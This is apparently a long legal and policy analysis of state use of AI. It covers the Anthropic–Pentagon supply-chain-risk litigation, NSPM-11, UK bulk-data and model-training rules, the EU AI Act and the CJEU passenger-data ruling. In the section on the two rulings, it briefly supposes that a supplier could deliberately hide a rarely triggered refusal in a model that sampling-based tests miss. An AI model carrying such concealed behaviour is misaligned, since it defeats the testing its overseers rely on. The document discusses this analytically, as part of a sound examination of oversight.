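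On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every departmental contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while compelling it to provide Claude would treat it as essential.

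Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

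The Department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also led the negotiations. Michael argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He said the company's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. A commander who reads that might reasonably wonder whether Claude would be available for the next operation.

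Anthropic says it never tried to stop any operation, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Department the company had no objection to this one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Negotiations also continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

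### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to bring two cases, which had different outcomes.

Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. The court also found that the first statute did not apply, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. But Lin said the Department was free to choose another supplier. The ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing the government's terms, but gives it no right to restrict an agency that would rather buy elsewhere.

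The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Department by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The second statute, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" meant deliberately deceptive acts, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

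The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. The majority was concerned about the next model rather than a hidden off-switch in the current one. Anthropic shapes each version through training, and the Department can't keep using an old version forever. Lin's answer was that the Department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. Whether that is enough depends on how well testers can find behaviour that a supplier has deliberately hidden. Tests only sample what a model does, so they could miss a refusal that appears in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

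But that concern applies to every supplier. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Department no longer trusted it. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

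The designation under the 2018 law remains in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

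The Department is moving away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Department was fast-tracking the move and was poised to take all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. The break was not total, since news reports in April said the NSA, which is part of the Department, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. But a ban in Anthropic's contract cannot limit work that the Department does with another supplier's model.

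### What OpenAI and Google accepted

The litigation reveals much less about the contract terms of Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The January order covered every new contract for AI services, so unless OpenAI and Google negotiated exceptions, they would have had to accept "any lawful use" and could not have forbidden a lawful use by contract.

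OpenAI may have kept a different kind of limit. It announced a deal with the Department at about the time that Anthropic's talks collapsed, and reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to staff, written within hours of Anthropic losing the customer to OpenAI. If the layer works, OpenAI would have technical safeguards but no contractual right to object if the Department found a lawful way around them, whereas Anthropic had a contractual right that it couldn't enforce technically.

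The main evidence about Google is the January order, which shows what the Department demanded but not what Google signed. Opinion varied within OpenAI and Google, and some employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of close relationships between the armed forces and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain the records.

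### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

In June, while both cases were under way, the White House made the Department's position general policy through NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a system that staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

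A second clause requires the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by supplying its model through a larger contractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

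Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the text does not mention usage policies or require suppliers to accept all lawful uses. A company that can neither see nor stop a forbidden use arguably has no ability to "prevent use", and according to the evidence in California, Claude Gov already met that standard. Officials could reply that a right to sue, or to withhold the next model, is also a way to prevent use.

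A contract term that forbids only unlawful surveillance should cause no conflict, because NSPM-11 forbids that too. Conflict arises when a supplier forbids something lawful, which is also the only case in which its restriction goes beyond the law. The memorandum makes it easier for agencies to reject such terms by directing them to use models from several suppliers, so that no single company is indispensable. In their assessment of the memorandum, Nguyen emphasizes the government's effort to manage its dependence on technology it cannot build, while Horowitz asks what the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

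### Who should set the limits

The case for letting elected governments decide what agencies use AI for begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not a company's board. Companies also change owners, leaders and opinions. An agency with five suppliers might face five lists of forbidden uses, and it could not always explain a secret operation to a company to get an exception. Any right to restrict use would also extend to suppliers with very different politics. Someone who welcomes a ban on mass surveillance might object if a supplier barred the use of its model to investigate violent extremists whom the supplier sympathised with.

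In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in Amodei's statement of 26 February, which said that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

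Defenders of supplier limits can answer that elected officials often haven't made the decision in question. A statute that predates large language models may not address a particular use, and the legal opinion that does may be secret. The supplier's terms may then be the only limit that anyone outside the agency set before the use began. The supplier also knows where its model fails, which was the basis for much of Anthropic's argument. And the supplier can't veto the use by refusing, because the government can buy another model, build one or ask Congress for a law.

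If the government can easily switch to another supplier, one company's restriction on how agencies use its AI leaves democratic authority intact but does little to protect anyone. The same restriction would protect people if every capable supplier imposed it, but a few companies would then be making public policy.

### A lawful use that nobody has debated

Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel, purchase and social media records on the residents of an American city, and no law forbids combining them. The agency wants to use a language model to write a one-page profile of every resident, updated weekly, for counter-terrorism analysts. Legislators never considered such a project, perhaps because it would once have taken thousands of clerks.

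Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the project can begin once the agency's lawyers approve it. The President and the agency head remain formally accountable, and Congress could ban such profiles. But voters can't judge a programme they have never heard of, and the lack of a ban is poor evidence that Congress agreed to it. The ban in NSPM-11 would not stop the project, because it covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The argument from elected government is much stronger when elected officials have publicly considered the use than when they have only failed to prohibit it.

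Anthropic's terms would probably forbid the profiles. The agency would have to argue that analysing records it already holds is not "mass surveillance", ask for an exception, or change supplier. Each option has the advantage of making someone consider the purpose before any profile exists. But if the agency went ahead on its own network, Anthropic would be unlikely to find out. A supplier that had accepted all lawful uses would have no contractual ground to object.

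Even that protection disappears if the project moves to a foreign city, because the ban on mass surveillance covers only Americans and Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The public would have debated the project no more than before. A supplier's restrictions cover the uses it chose to worry about and could get a customer to accept limits on. They can make an agency pause to justify a new use, but only a public law could bind every supplier and agency and give inspectors and courts rules to enforce.

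## How Britain sets purposes for its intelligence agencies

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers the use of bulk data by MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6, whichever company supplies their software. It requires ministers and judges to approve purposes before anyone examines the data. But Parliament wrote the Act around the moment when an analyst looks at something, and a model can do a great deal before and after that.

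### One cable, from warrant to analyst

If GCHQ wanted to tap a cable that carries internet traffic between Europe and the Middle East, partly to find arms smugglers, it would need a bulk interception warrant. The UK Government's *Interception of communications code of practice* explains how it would get one. The warrant's main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, or data about those communications. The warrant does not have to name anyone, and could in principle cover everything on the cable.

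GCHQ must show that the warrant is necessary in the interests of national security. It may add that the warrant is also necessary to prevent or detect serious crime, or to protect the country's economic well-being where that is relevant to national security. These statutory grounds are almost as broad as the agency's mission.

Operational purposes are the reasons for which staff may select bulk material for examination. The heads of the agencies keep a central list of them, and a Secretary of State, a senior minister, must approve each entry. The minister must be satisfied that the entry is more detailed than the statutory grounds, but the Act sets no other standard of detail. "Stopping arms shipments to militias" would pass easily, but on the wording alone "countering terrorism" might pass too, since it is more specific than "national security".

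Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee receives the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it at least once a year. The Act does not require anyone to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the entries are. The first proposal, a clause in the UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Bill*, was looser still. It would have let a warrant cover whatever the agency's head considered an operational purpose, with no central list and no minister approving each entry.

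The warrant must then specify which of the listed purposes apply to the cable. The Act allows it to specify all of them, and the government's code describes this as "highly likely", so the warrant usually does not narrow the list.

The Secretary of State personally decides whether to issue the warrant. The minister must consider the interception proportionate and believe that examining the material is, or may be, necessary for each purpose. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge, then reviews those conclusions. The judge applies the principles of judicial review, which generally means asking whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, not what the judge would have decided. If the judge refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the oversight body, to reconsider, but cannot appeal further. A warrant lasts six months and can be renewed.

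Once the tap is running, GCHQ's systems filter the traffic and discard a significant proportion of it. Complex searches of the remainder pick out what looks most valuable. An analyst selects particular messages to examine only after this, and there must be a record of why examining them is proportionate and necessary for at least one operational purpose on the warrant. Internal auditors and the Commissioner's inspectors can check these records. The agency needs a separate warrant for an analyst to read the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands.

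A minister sets the general purpose by approving an entry on the list, and an analyst sets the particular purpose when selecting a message. Once an analyst has properly selected a message, the agency may copy, disclose and keep it on any relevant ground, not only the one for which it was selected, if doing so is necessary and proportionate.

Agencies can also add a purpose while a warrant is running and use it to search messages they had already intercepted. A minister and a Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the change first. After a sudden terrorist attack, the minister can act alone, and the Commissioner has three working days to review the decision. A refusal cancels the new purpose but does not make the searches that analysts have already run unlawful.

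Britain's list of purposes is secret, whereas the American lists in Executive Order 14086 are mostly public. However, a judge is involved each time a purpose from the British list is used in a warrant. This is probably the better check on a single operation, but publishing a list lets voters debate the purposes.

### The lighter regime for data with little privacy

Agencies also hold datasets that they did not intercept, such as directories and registers. In law, these are bulk personal datasets if most of the people in them are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agency. Under Parliament's original rules, an agency needed a warrant to keep such a dataset, and that warrant could also specify every purpose on a central list.

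The Home Office wanted a quicker regime for datasets that are hardly private. The *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed the proposal on condition that Judicial Commissioners had a say. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (UK Parliament, 2024) then created the regime, known as Part 7A. It covers datasets in which people could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy".

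The UK Government's *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for Part 7A, gives a telephone directory and a collection of edited news articles as easy cases. Decision-makers must consider the nature of the data, whether people made it public or agreed to its publication, whether an editor reviewed it, how widely known it is, and how much others have already used it. None of these factors is decisive. The country of origin can also matter, because in some countries anyone can obtain or buy personal data in bulk on public forums.

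The head of the agency, or an official acting on the head's behalf, authorises each dataset. The authorisation must be necessary for one of the agency's functions, so necessity is judged at the level of the agency's mission. The application must also state how staff will use the data. A Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve the decision, but reviews only whether the dataset passes the privacy test. If a Commissioner has already approved a category of datasets, the agency can add new ones to it without seeking a Commissioner's approval again.

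The wish to train models shaped these rules. Under the code, wide use of a dataset in data science is evidence that little privacy remains in it. The intended use can also affect the privacy test, and the code gives building and testing machine-learning models as an example. Data that would not routinely qualify may qualify if "capability development" is its only use. Agencies can define a whole category of datasets by that use, but they then need separate authorisation to use the datasets for anything else.

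The reasoning seems to be that a person loses less privacy when software extracts patterns from a file than when an officer reads it. That is plausible as a claim about the degree of intrusion, but it fits badly with a test of what people can expect, because someone whose details are in a dataset doesn't know whether an agency will train a model on them or look them up. According to Computer Weekly, Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who has co-written several studies of the agencies' use of AI, holds that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees it. The campaign group Privacy International objects to the category itself in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*. It considers the category contrary to long-standing principles of privacy law and short of safeguards that the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

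### What training leaves behind

The rules for intercepted messages depend on someone selecting a message, but training need not involve any selection. When GCHQ trains the arms-smuggling tool, software processes every message in the training set many times, including those of people nobody suspects.

Whether training a model requires an operational purpose depends largely on whether the model needs labels. If analysts must mark twenty thousand messages as relevant or irrelevant, they have to read them, and each reading needs an operational purpose. A language model can learn from raw text without anyone reading it. The code describes selection as the act of an "authorised person", so on a natural reading this kind of training involves no selection and the list of purposes does not apply. A Commissioner or court might take a stricter view, and in either case the agency would have to justify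 keeping the messages for as long as training takes.

Part 7A deals with training more directly, but its limits apply to the dataset. Suppose GCHQ obtains an archive of posts from a public forum used by both arms dealers and hobbyists, and authorises it for capability development only. Analysts may not search the archive for a suspect, but the model GCHQ trains on it can still score messages from the cable, which is presumably why GCHQ wanted the archive. GCHQ might not need to open the archive again to adapt the model to look for people-smugglers or protest organisers, so the restriction on the archive would not prevent that change.

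If an analyst finds private medical details in a Part 7A dataset, the agency must stop using that part of the data, remove it, and either delete it or seek a full warrant. But removing a record from the dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The agency would have to retrain the model without the record or show that its effect is negligible.

The law applies again when the agency uses the finished model. An analyst who examines an intercepted message because the model scored it 0.83 must still be able to justify the choice for an operational purpose. The analyst may truthfully say that the purpose was to stop arms shipments, but that doesn't explain why they chose this message over a million others. If the only explanation is the score, an inspector will find it hard to judge whether reading the message was necessary. The records will also contain nothing about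 the messages that the model ranked too low for anyone to select.

### What the agencies and their overseers have said about AI

Before the 2024 amendments, GCHQ commissioned a study of these problems from RUSI (2020), a defence think tank. The study treated "machine intrusion" as a legal and ethical issue in its own right. According to ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*, RUSI warned that AI could not replace human judgement and that the agencies needed updated guidance on privacy and human rights.

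GCHQ published a paper on AI ethics in 2021. *On Her Majesty's Secret Algorithm* summarises the uses GCHQ planned, which included finding images of child sexual abuse, tracing the finances of drug smugglers and human traffickers, and detecting deepfakes and networks of fake accounts. Few people would object to these aims, but the functions behind them are harder to approve, because a model that maps connections between traffickers could map connections within any group of people.

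Later public statements have focused more on speed. Privacy International quotes the then heads of MI6 and the CIA, who wrote in 2024 that their services used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and were training it to test the secrecy of their own operations. Neither task has much to do with choosing targets, but the two heads did not indicate what limits apply when a model helps choose them.

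The most detailed British guidance comes from the Technology Advisory Panel, which helps the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), to understand surveillance technology. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes the panel as a small group of academics, former spies and technical experts. The panel's *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) listed machine-learning training sets among the possible uses of data. Its chair, Muffy Calder, then co-wrote a fuller framework on how automated analysis intrudes on privacy, published by the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023). The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) builds on that framework, with questions for each stage of a model's life. The table applies some of them to the arms-smuggling tool, with invented answers.

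| Stage | Question, in brief | A possible answer for the smuggling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Why is the past a good guide to future behaviour, and why won't simple rules do? | Smugglers' slang changes too fast for a fixed list of words, but it may also outrun the model |
| Development | Could developers use less data? | Twenty thousand messages work almost as well as two million |
| Operation | Can people inspect the results at the rate the model produces them? | Not if the tool flags 5,000 messages a day for four analysts |
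| Use of results | Do results go straight into another model? | Flagged messages retrain the tool, so its early mistakes may reinforce themselves |

More intrusion during training could mean less when the model is in use, because a tool that has learned from more innocent messages may flag fewer of them later. Whether that justifies the extra intrusion depends partly on who is affected at each stage, since the people whose messages are in the training set are not necessarily those whom the better model would spare.

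The aid also complicates the usual case for human review by asking whether human inspection is necessary and feasible, and whether the agency could reduce it. An analyst who checks a flagged message may correct the model, but also reads a stranger's correspondence. Adding reviewers can improve control while reducing privacy, so an agency needs to know which errors it expects them to catch.

These are good questions, but the aid does not require any agency to answer them. The panel describes the aid as a practical guide with no right or wrong answers, separate from the legal test of proportionality. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page states that the panel's advice does not represent IPCO's regulatory position. The American framework of 2024 required agencies to answer some of the same questions unless an official waived the requirement. Inspectors may well use the aid when they question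 an agency, but the public cannot tell how often they do.

### Privacy International's case and the government's

Privacy International's report of November 2026 is the broadest public criticism of these arrangements. It covers how the agencies use AI and how the law regulates them. Its findings on how the agencies use AI rest largely on inference from limited public information. Its findings on regulation are better supported because the laws are public. The group examined data protection law, human rights and equality law, and the Investigatory Powers Act.

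The report finds two kinds of gap. First, the agencies can obtain exemptions from general safeguards, including some in data protection, human rights and equality law. Second, protection then depends mostly on specialised law, mainly the Investigatory Powers Act, which Privacy International argues leaves serious gaps now that agencies use AI. The law's treatment of training AI systems supports this argument. But the group goes further than its evidence when it concludes that British agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". Ministers, judges and inspectors do constrain the data that feeds these systems, and secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how well the agencies' internal rules constrain other aspects of their use of AI.

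It recommends making existing safeguards more effective and banning some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. In a submission to a United Nations expert the year before, Privacy International (2025) had argued that safeguards cannot adequately reduce some of the risks of AI in counter-terrorism. If so, approving those uses more carefully would not be enough. A parliamentary committee has since reached a similar view, though it was looking at AI across society. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls British law on AI "patchy and confused" and asks for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. However, the committee credited the government with important steps to reduce risks, especially around national security.

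In its code, the government argues that agencies need "operational agility" because threats change, and that new operational purposes will be necessary over time. If a warrant named only arms smuggling and the same cable turned out to carry messages about a bomb plot, analysts would need another approval before reading them. A central list also lets ministers review every purpose at once, whereas inconsistencies might go unnoticed across hundreds of differently worded warrants. The emergency procedure somewhat weakens the case for flexibility, since it already lets a minister add a purpose before a judge has considered it.

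The purposes are also kept secret because a detailed list could reveal to a smuggling network that GCHQ was interested in its region or methods. Even the telecommunications companies that help with an interception are unlikely to see the purposes on the warrant, and IPCO considers much of the panel's advice too sensitive to publish. The risk of alerting targets is a strong reason to withhold precise targets and techniques. But a smuggler would gain almost nothing from knowing general rules about what a model may do, such as whether its score alone can justify reading someone's messages, so the risk is a weak reason to withhold those rules.

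A published ban on automated decisions would pass that test, and it might not restrict the agencies much. If Britain's agencies, like New Zealand's, do not let AI make decisions, the ban would mainly protect against a later change of policy. However, it would not cover the arms-smuggling tool, because an analyst formally makes every decision when using it.

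## What European law requires of automated analysis

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act regulates the intelligence agencies. The European Union (EU), which Britain left in 2020, regulates police forces in detail but leaves most national security work to its member states. A detective and an intelligence officer in the same member state can therefore run the same model on the same suspect under very different rules.

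### Police work and national security

The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, follows that division. The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). The exclusion therefore applies to a private contractor that works only on national security, but not to an intelligence service when it helps to solve ordinary burglaries.

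Counter-terrorism falls on both sides of this line, because a bomb plot is both a crime and a threat to the state. In a ruling on air passenger data, the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2022), observed that terrorism can seriously destabilise a country, which distinguishes it from the general risk of serious crime. But the ruling concerned an EU directive that helps police forces find terrorists, so counter-terrorism is also police work.

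Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog in 2024, argues that the AI Act's exclusion for national security contradicts earlier case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security when it makes telecommunications companies keep or hand over data. A future ruling might therefore narrow the AI Act's exclusion. EU data protection law also excludes national security, but the court's earlier rulings already limit that exclusion.

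Data protection law imposes purpose limitation on the police. Under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, they must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may reuse it for a different policing purpose if a law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. The directive also bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, unless a law allows them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It has no specific rule on training models, so a force that wanted to train a search tool on last year's smuggling intercepts would have to show that training served the original purpose, or find a law that permits the new one.

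A treaty may eventually add to these rules. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation that is separate from the EU and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record, listed 21 signatories by October 2026, including Britain and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. Even then, states will not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law.

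### What the AI Act asks of police

The AI Act attaches most of its duties to a system's "intended purpose". This is the use intended by the provider, usually the company that develops the system, including the context and conditions of use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider writes down the purpose, whereas the agency did so under the American framework of 2024. Providers describe the system's function much more than any single use.

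How strictly the Act regulates a system depends on its intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes those intended for profiling people during criminal investigations and for assessing whether someone entering the country is a security risk. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only performs a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A supplier therefore could not avoid the duties by calling a watch-list model a sorting aid.

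This approach works less well for general-purpose models, whose makers may never mention policing. Under the Act, a police force that uses a large language model to rank suspects has changed the model's intended purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. That closes a loophole if somebody notices the change, but an analyst who starts pasting suspects' files into a chatbot may not realise that this has made the force a provider.

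The European Commission's *Article 14*, its online text of the human oversight duty, sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must make possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers are responsible for enabling this. These requirements cover understanding and directing a system, which are two parts of meaningful human control, but they do not require anyone to review each output or to have enough time to do it well.

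For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the most likely users are police, border and asylum authorities, and national or EU law can waive the second check for them where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these oversight duties binds the police yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such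 changes.

The AI Act's bans already apply. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A model that scored travellers as likely terrorists from their age, nationality and habits alone would probably break this rule, and adding a reviewer who saw only the same profile might not make it lawful. Police may use real-time face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as preventing a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack.

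The table shows what applies in December 2026.

| Rule | Police | Intelligence service working only on national security |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's bans | In force since 2 February 2025 | Excluded |
| AI Act's duty to help staff understand AI | In force, though the 2026 amendment weakened it | Excluded |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older systems | Excluded |
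| EU data protection law | In force | Largely excluded, within limits set by the CJEU |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not in force | Not in force, and states may leave national security out |

### One tool for two services

If a company sells the arms-smuggling search tool to both the police and an intelligence service, the tool's purpose is not exclusively national security, so the company must make it comply with the AI Act. The intelligence service can still use its copy for national security without following the Act's rules for users. It therefore gets a tool with a working stop function and decent instructions, but the Act does not require it to appoint anyone to oversee the tool.

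If the company designed the tool only for the intelligence service, the Act does not apply until someone uses it for something else. If the service lends it to detectives, even temporarily, their police force is responsible for making sure it complies. That could be impractical if the service built the tool in secret, since the police may have no access to the training data or technical documents.

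The Act does not settle what happens if the service keeps the tool and passes the police a name. The service would argue that it used the tool exclusively for national security, and that intelligence services have always given the police tips. A suspect's lawyer could reply that a tool whose results regularly lead to arrests is no longer used exclusively for national security. Data protection law offers some protection here, because the police need a legal ground for using the name and generally cannot act against the person on an automated result alone.

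### The ruling on air passenger data

The CJEU's ruling of June 2022 is much more detailed about how automated suspicion should work. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the information that airlines hold about each booking. An EU directive requires airlines to send these records for every flight into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit, which checks all passengers before they arrive or depart.

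Software first compares the records with databases or with "pre-determined criteria" that may indicate a terrorist or serious criminal. If it finds a match, a member of the unit reviews the case individually and decides whether to pass it to the police or another competent authority.

The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. Units may search the records only for terrorist offences and for serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. Belgium had also allowed them to process the data for its intelligence services' monitoring work, but the court held that the directive rules out any purpose it does not list. An intelligence service could presumably still receive a match on a suspected terrorist, but it could not use the records to follow, for example, a foreign government's lobbyists.

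The directive lets units compare passengers with "relevant databases", a phrase that could be read very broadly. The court limited it to databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. It rejected a reading that would let units mine the databases of security and intelligence agencies, since this could produce a detailed profile of someone merely because they planned to fly.

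Criteria must meet stricter conditions. They must target people whom officials might reasonably suspect, and officials can base them on how people prepare for and take a flight. A hypothetical criterion is paying cash the day before departure for a one-way ticket on a known smuggling route. The criteria must also take into account circumstances that make a passenger less suspicious, such as years of regular business trips on that route. They may not rely, even indirectly, on race, religion, political opinions or similar characteristics. Officials must review the criteria regularly and use lessons from past matches to reduce false positives.

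The court noted that the automated step has a fairly substantial margin of error, so a person must then review every match, using clear and objective criteria that the unit has set for its staff. The unit must not pass a case on unless the reviewer finds grounds for reasonable suspicion, and it must keep records of both the automated step and the review. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where applicable.

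The ruling requires a person to examine each match and find an independent reason for suspicion, which is more demanding than the AI Act's requirement that people be able to override the system. A passenger who faces a decision must also be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, but need not be shown them during the administrative process. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the software applied them. The passenger must be able to do so too, except where state security is at risk.

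### Whether a trained model could pass

On machine learning, the court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, especially its criteria and their weights. A model that adjusted its own weights after every flight would clearly break this rule, since the criteria used to flag a passenger on Friday might not be those officials approved on Monday.

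A model that developers train once and then freeze does not modify anything, so the wording of that sentence would allow it. The wording might also allow a model that developers retrain each month, if officials properly review each new version before using it.

But the court also objected to opacity, warning that people might be unable to understand why an AI program had found a match. The individual review could then become redundant, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy because they could not show that a result was discriminatory. Freezing a model with billions of weights does not answer this objection, because its scores would be consistent but still unexplained.

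Commentators disagree about how far the ban goes. Thönnes, in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the ruling as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release issued when he was a member of the European Parliament, takes it to forbid any black-box machine learning that assigns passengers a risk value. Breyer's reading goes further than the court's sentence about self-learning systems, but it fits the court's reasons. The table gives the most plausible result for four kinds of system, though only the result for the last is certain.

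| System | Do the criteria stay fixed between reviews? | Can people explain a match? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel patterns that officials wrote down | Yes | Yes | Allowed, if targeted and non-discriminatory |
| A small frozen model with eight readable factors | Yes | Mostly | Probably allowed |
| A frozen model with billions of weights | Yes, but nobody can state them | Often not | Probably forbidden |
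| A model that changes its own weights without review | No | Often not | Forbidden |

Developers could also use machine learning to find patterns in old cases and let officials choose which to adopt as written criteria. The software that checks passengers would then contain no learned model. This arrangement seems compatible with the court's wording, although Thönnes's reading might restrict it. It would also be the easiest to defend before a judge, because an official could explain why each criterion was included.

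A unit also could not leave a frozen model alone for years, because it must review its criteria regularly and update them as circumstances change. Someone must therefore keep testing the model and replace it when smugglers change their habits. The court wanted the criteria to be changed only by people who could justify the changes.

The ruling interprets one directive about one kind of data. It does not forbid police from using machine learning elsewhere, and the arms-smuggling tool, which searches intercepted messages, would fall outside it. But its reasoning about opacity and effective remedies rests on fundamental rights, so lawyers will probably raise it against other systems.

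### Germany's sliding scale

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, took a different approach in *Automated data analysis* (2023), a February ruling on police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. The ruling left the choice of technology fairly open and made the permitted depth of analysis depend on what the police were trying to prevent.

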